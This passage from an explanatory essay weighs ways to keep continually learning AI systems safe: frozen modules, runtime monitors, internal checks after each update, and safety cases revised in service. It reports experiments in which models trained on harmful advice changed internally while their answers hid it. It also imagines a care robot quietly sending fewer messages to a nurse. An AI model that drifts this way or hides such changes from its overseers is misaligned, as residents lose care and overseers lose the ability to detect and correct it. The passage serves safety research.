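Separation is harder in a neural network, because freezing one component does not guarantee that the rest of the system will use it as before. In the driving experiment, the Diffusion Planner's original weights stayed frozen, and the added modules amounted to only 0.61% of its parameters. It still failed 28 of the 48 drives that it had passed before, because the modules changed the signals passing through the original weights.

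A fixed part gives stronger protection if it can override the rest of the system, as a runtime monitor that limits grip force does. Not every safety behaviour can be handled by a fixed part. To decide whether to message the nurse, the care robot must judge what the resident said and meant, and its learning is supposed to improve that kind of judgement. Separate modules also have a practical drawback, according to *Physical AI*, because the system must store them and choose the right one for each situation.

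Chan asks whether a network could have a core of values that hardly change with experience, surrounded by beliefs that change easily. There is some evidence that retraining mostly adds a shallow layer over what a network has already learned. Researchers have yet to settle how to build a dependable core and how to make sure it contains the right values.

### Internal checks after each update

Researchers could also look inside the network after an update. The Oxford Martin essay compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected, instead of watching it drive for an hour. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those after every batch of updates. This might take less work than asking the model thousands of questions, and could reveal damage before it affected behaviour.

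Kaplan's experiments provide some evidence that readings of a model's internal activity can reveal changes that its answers don't show. As the harmful share of the reasoning model's training data grew, its internal readings moved steadily while its answers stayed almost the same. Switching off the model's reasoning confirmed that its behaviour had changed, so the readings weren't a false alarm. In the other model, which doesn't reason before answering, the readings and the answers got worse together.

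*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that internal signals can also predict whether a retrained model will show emergent misalignment.

These checks cover only the traits that researchers have learned to read, so a system could become unsafe in some other way while the known features stayed intact. Learning might also change what a feature does, and a reading would then no longer mean what it meant at release. The Oxford Martin essay says that mature methods for tracking such changes don't exist. To run these checks, outsiders would need access to the model's internals, which most companies don't give them. Kaplan's results come from two small models that he deliberately trained on harmful advice, and they don't show that the method works on a product that learns from its users.

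### Safety cases that change in service

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The maker of a learning system would have to revise its safety case while the system is in service. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping numbered versions of the specifications behind the safety case and updating them as the model, its training data, its surroundings and the evidence from use change.

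Suppose the care robot's safety case includes the claim that it can always stop in time for a person in its path if it stays below a stated speed. If the robot learns to move faster, that claim no longer applies, and the robot has to slow down until someone provides new evidence. The claim that it understands slurred speech can remain, because that doesn't depend on how fast the robot moves.

This catches changes that undermine a stated assumption. It would miss the care robot sending fewer and fewer messages if nobody had written down that the nurse depends on them. It also takes work, since ten thousand robots that learn separately could each need their own revisions. The maker could automate simple checks, such as whether a robot stays within its speed limit, but people would still have to judge whether a new kind of behaviour was acceptable.

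Zheng and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, and they list certifying a system throughout its life as one of the unsolved problems. The Oxford Martin essay goes further, proposing that regulators monitor a system's behaviour in real time. For a care robot, that could mean continuously sending a regulator data from someone's bedroom, so residents would need a say in what the robot collects.
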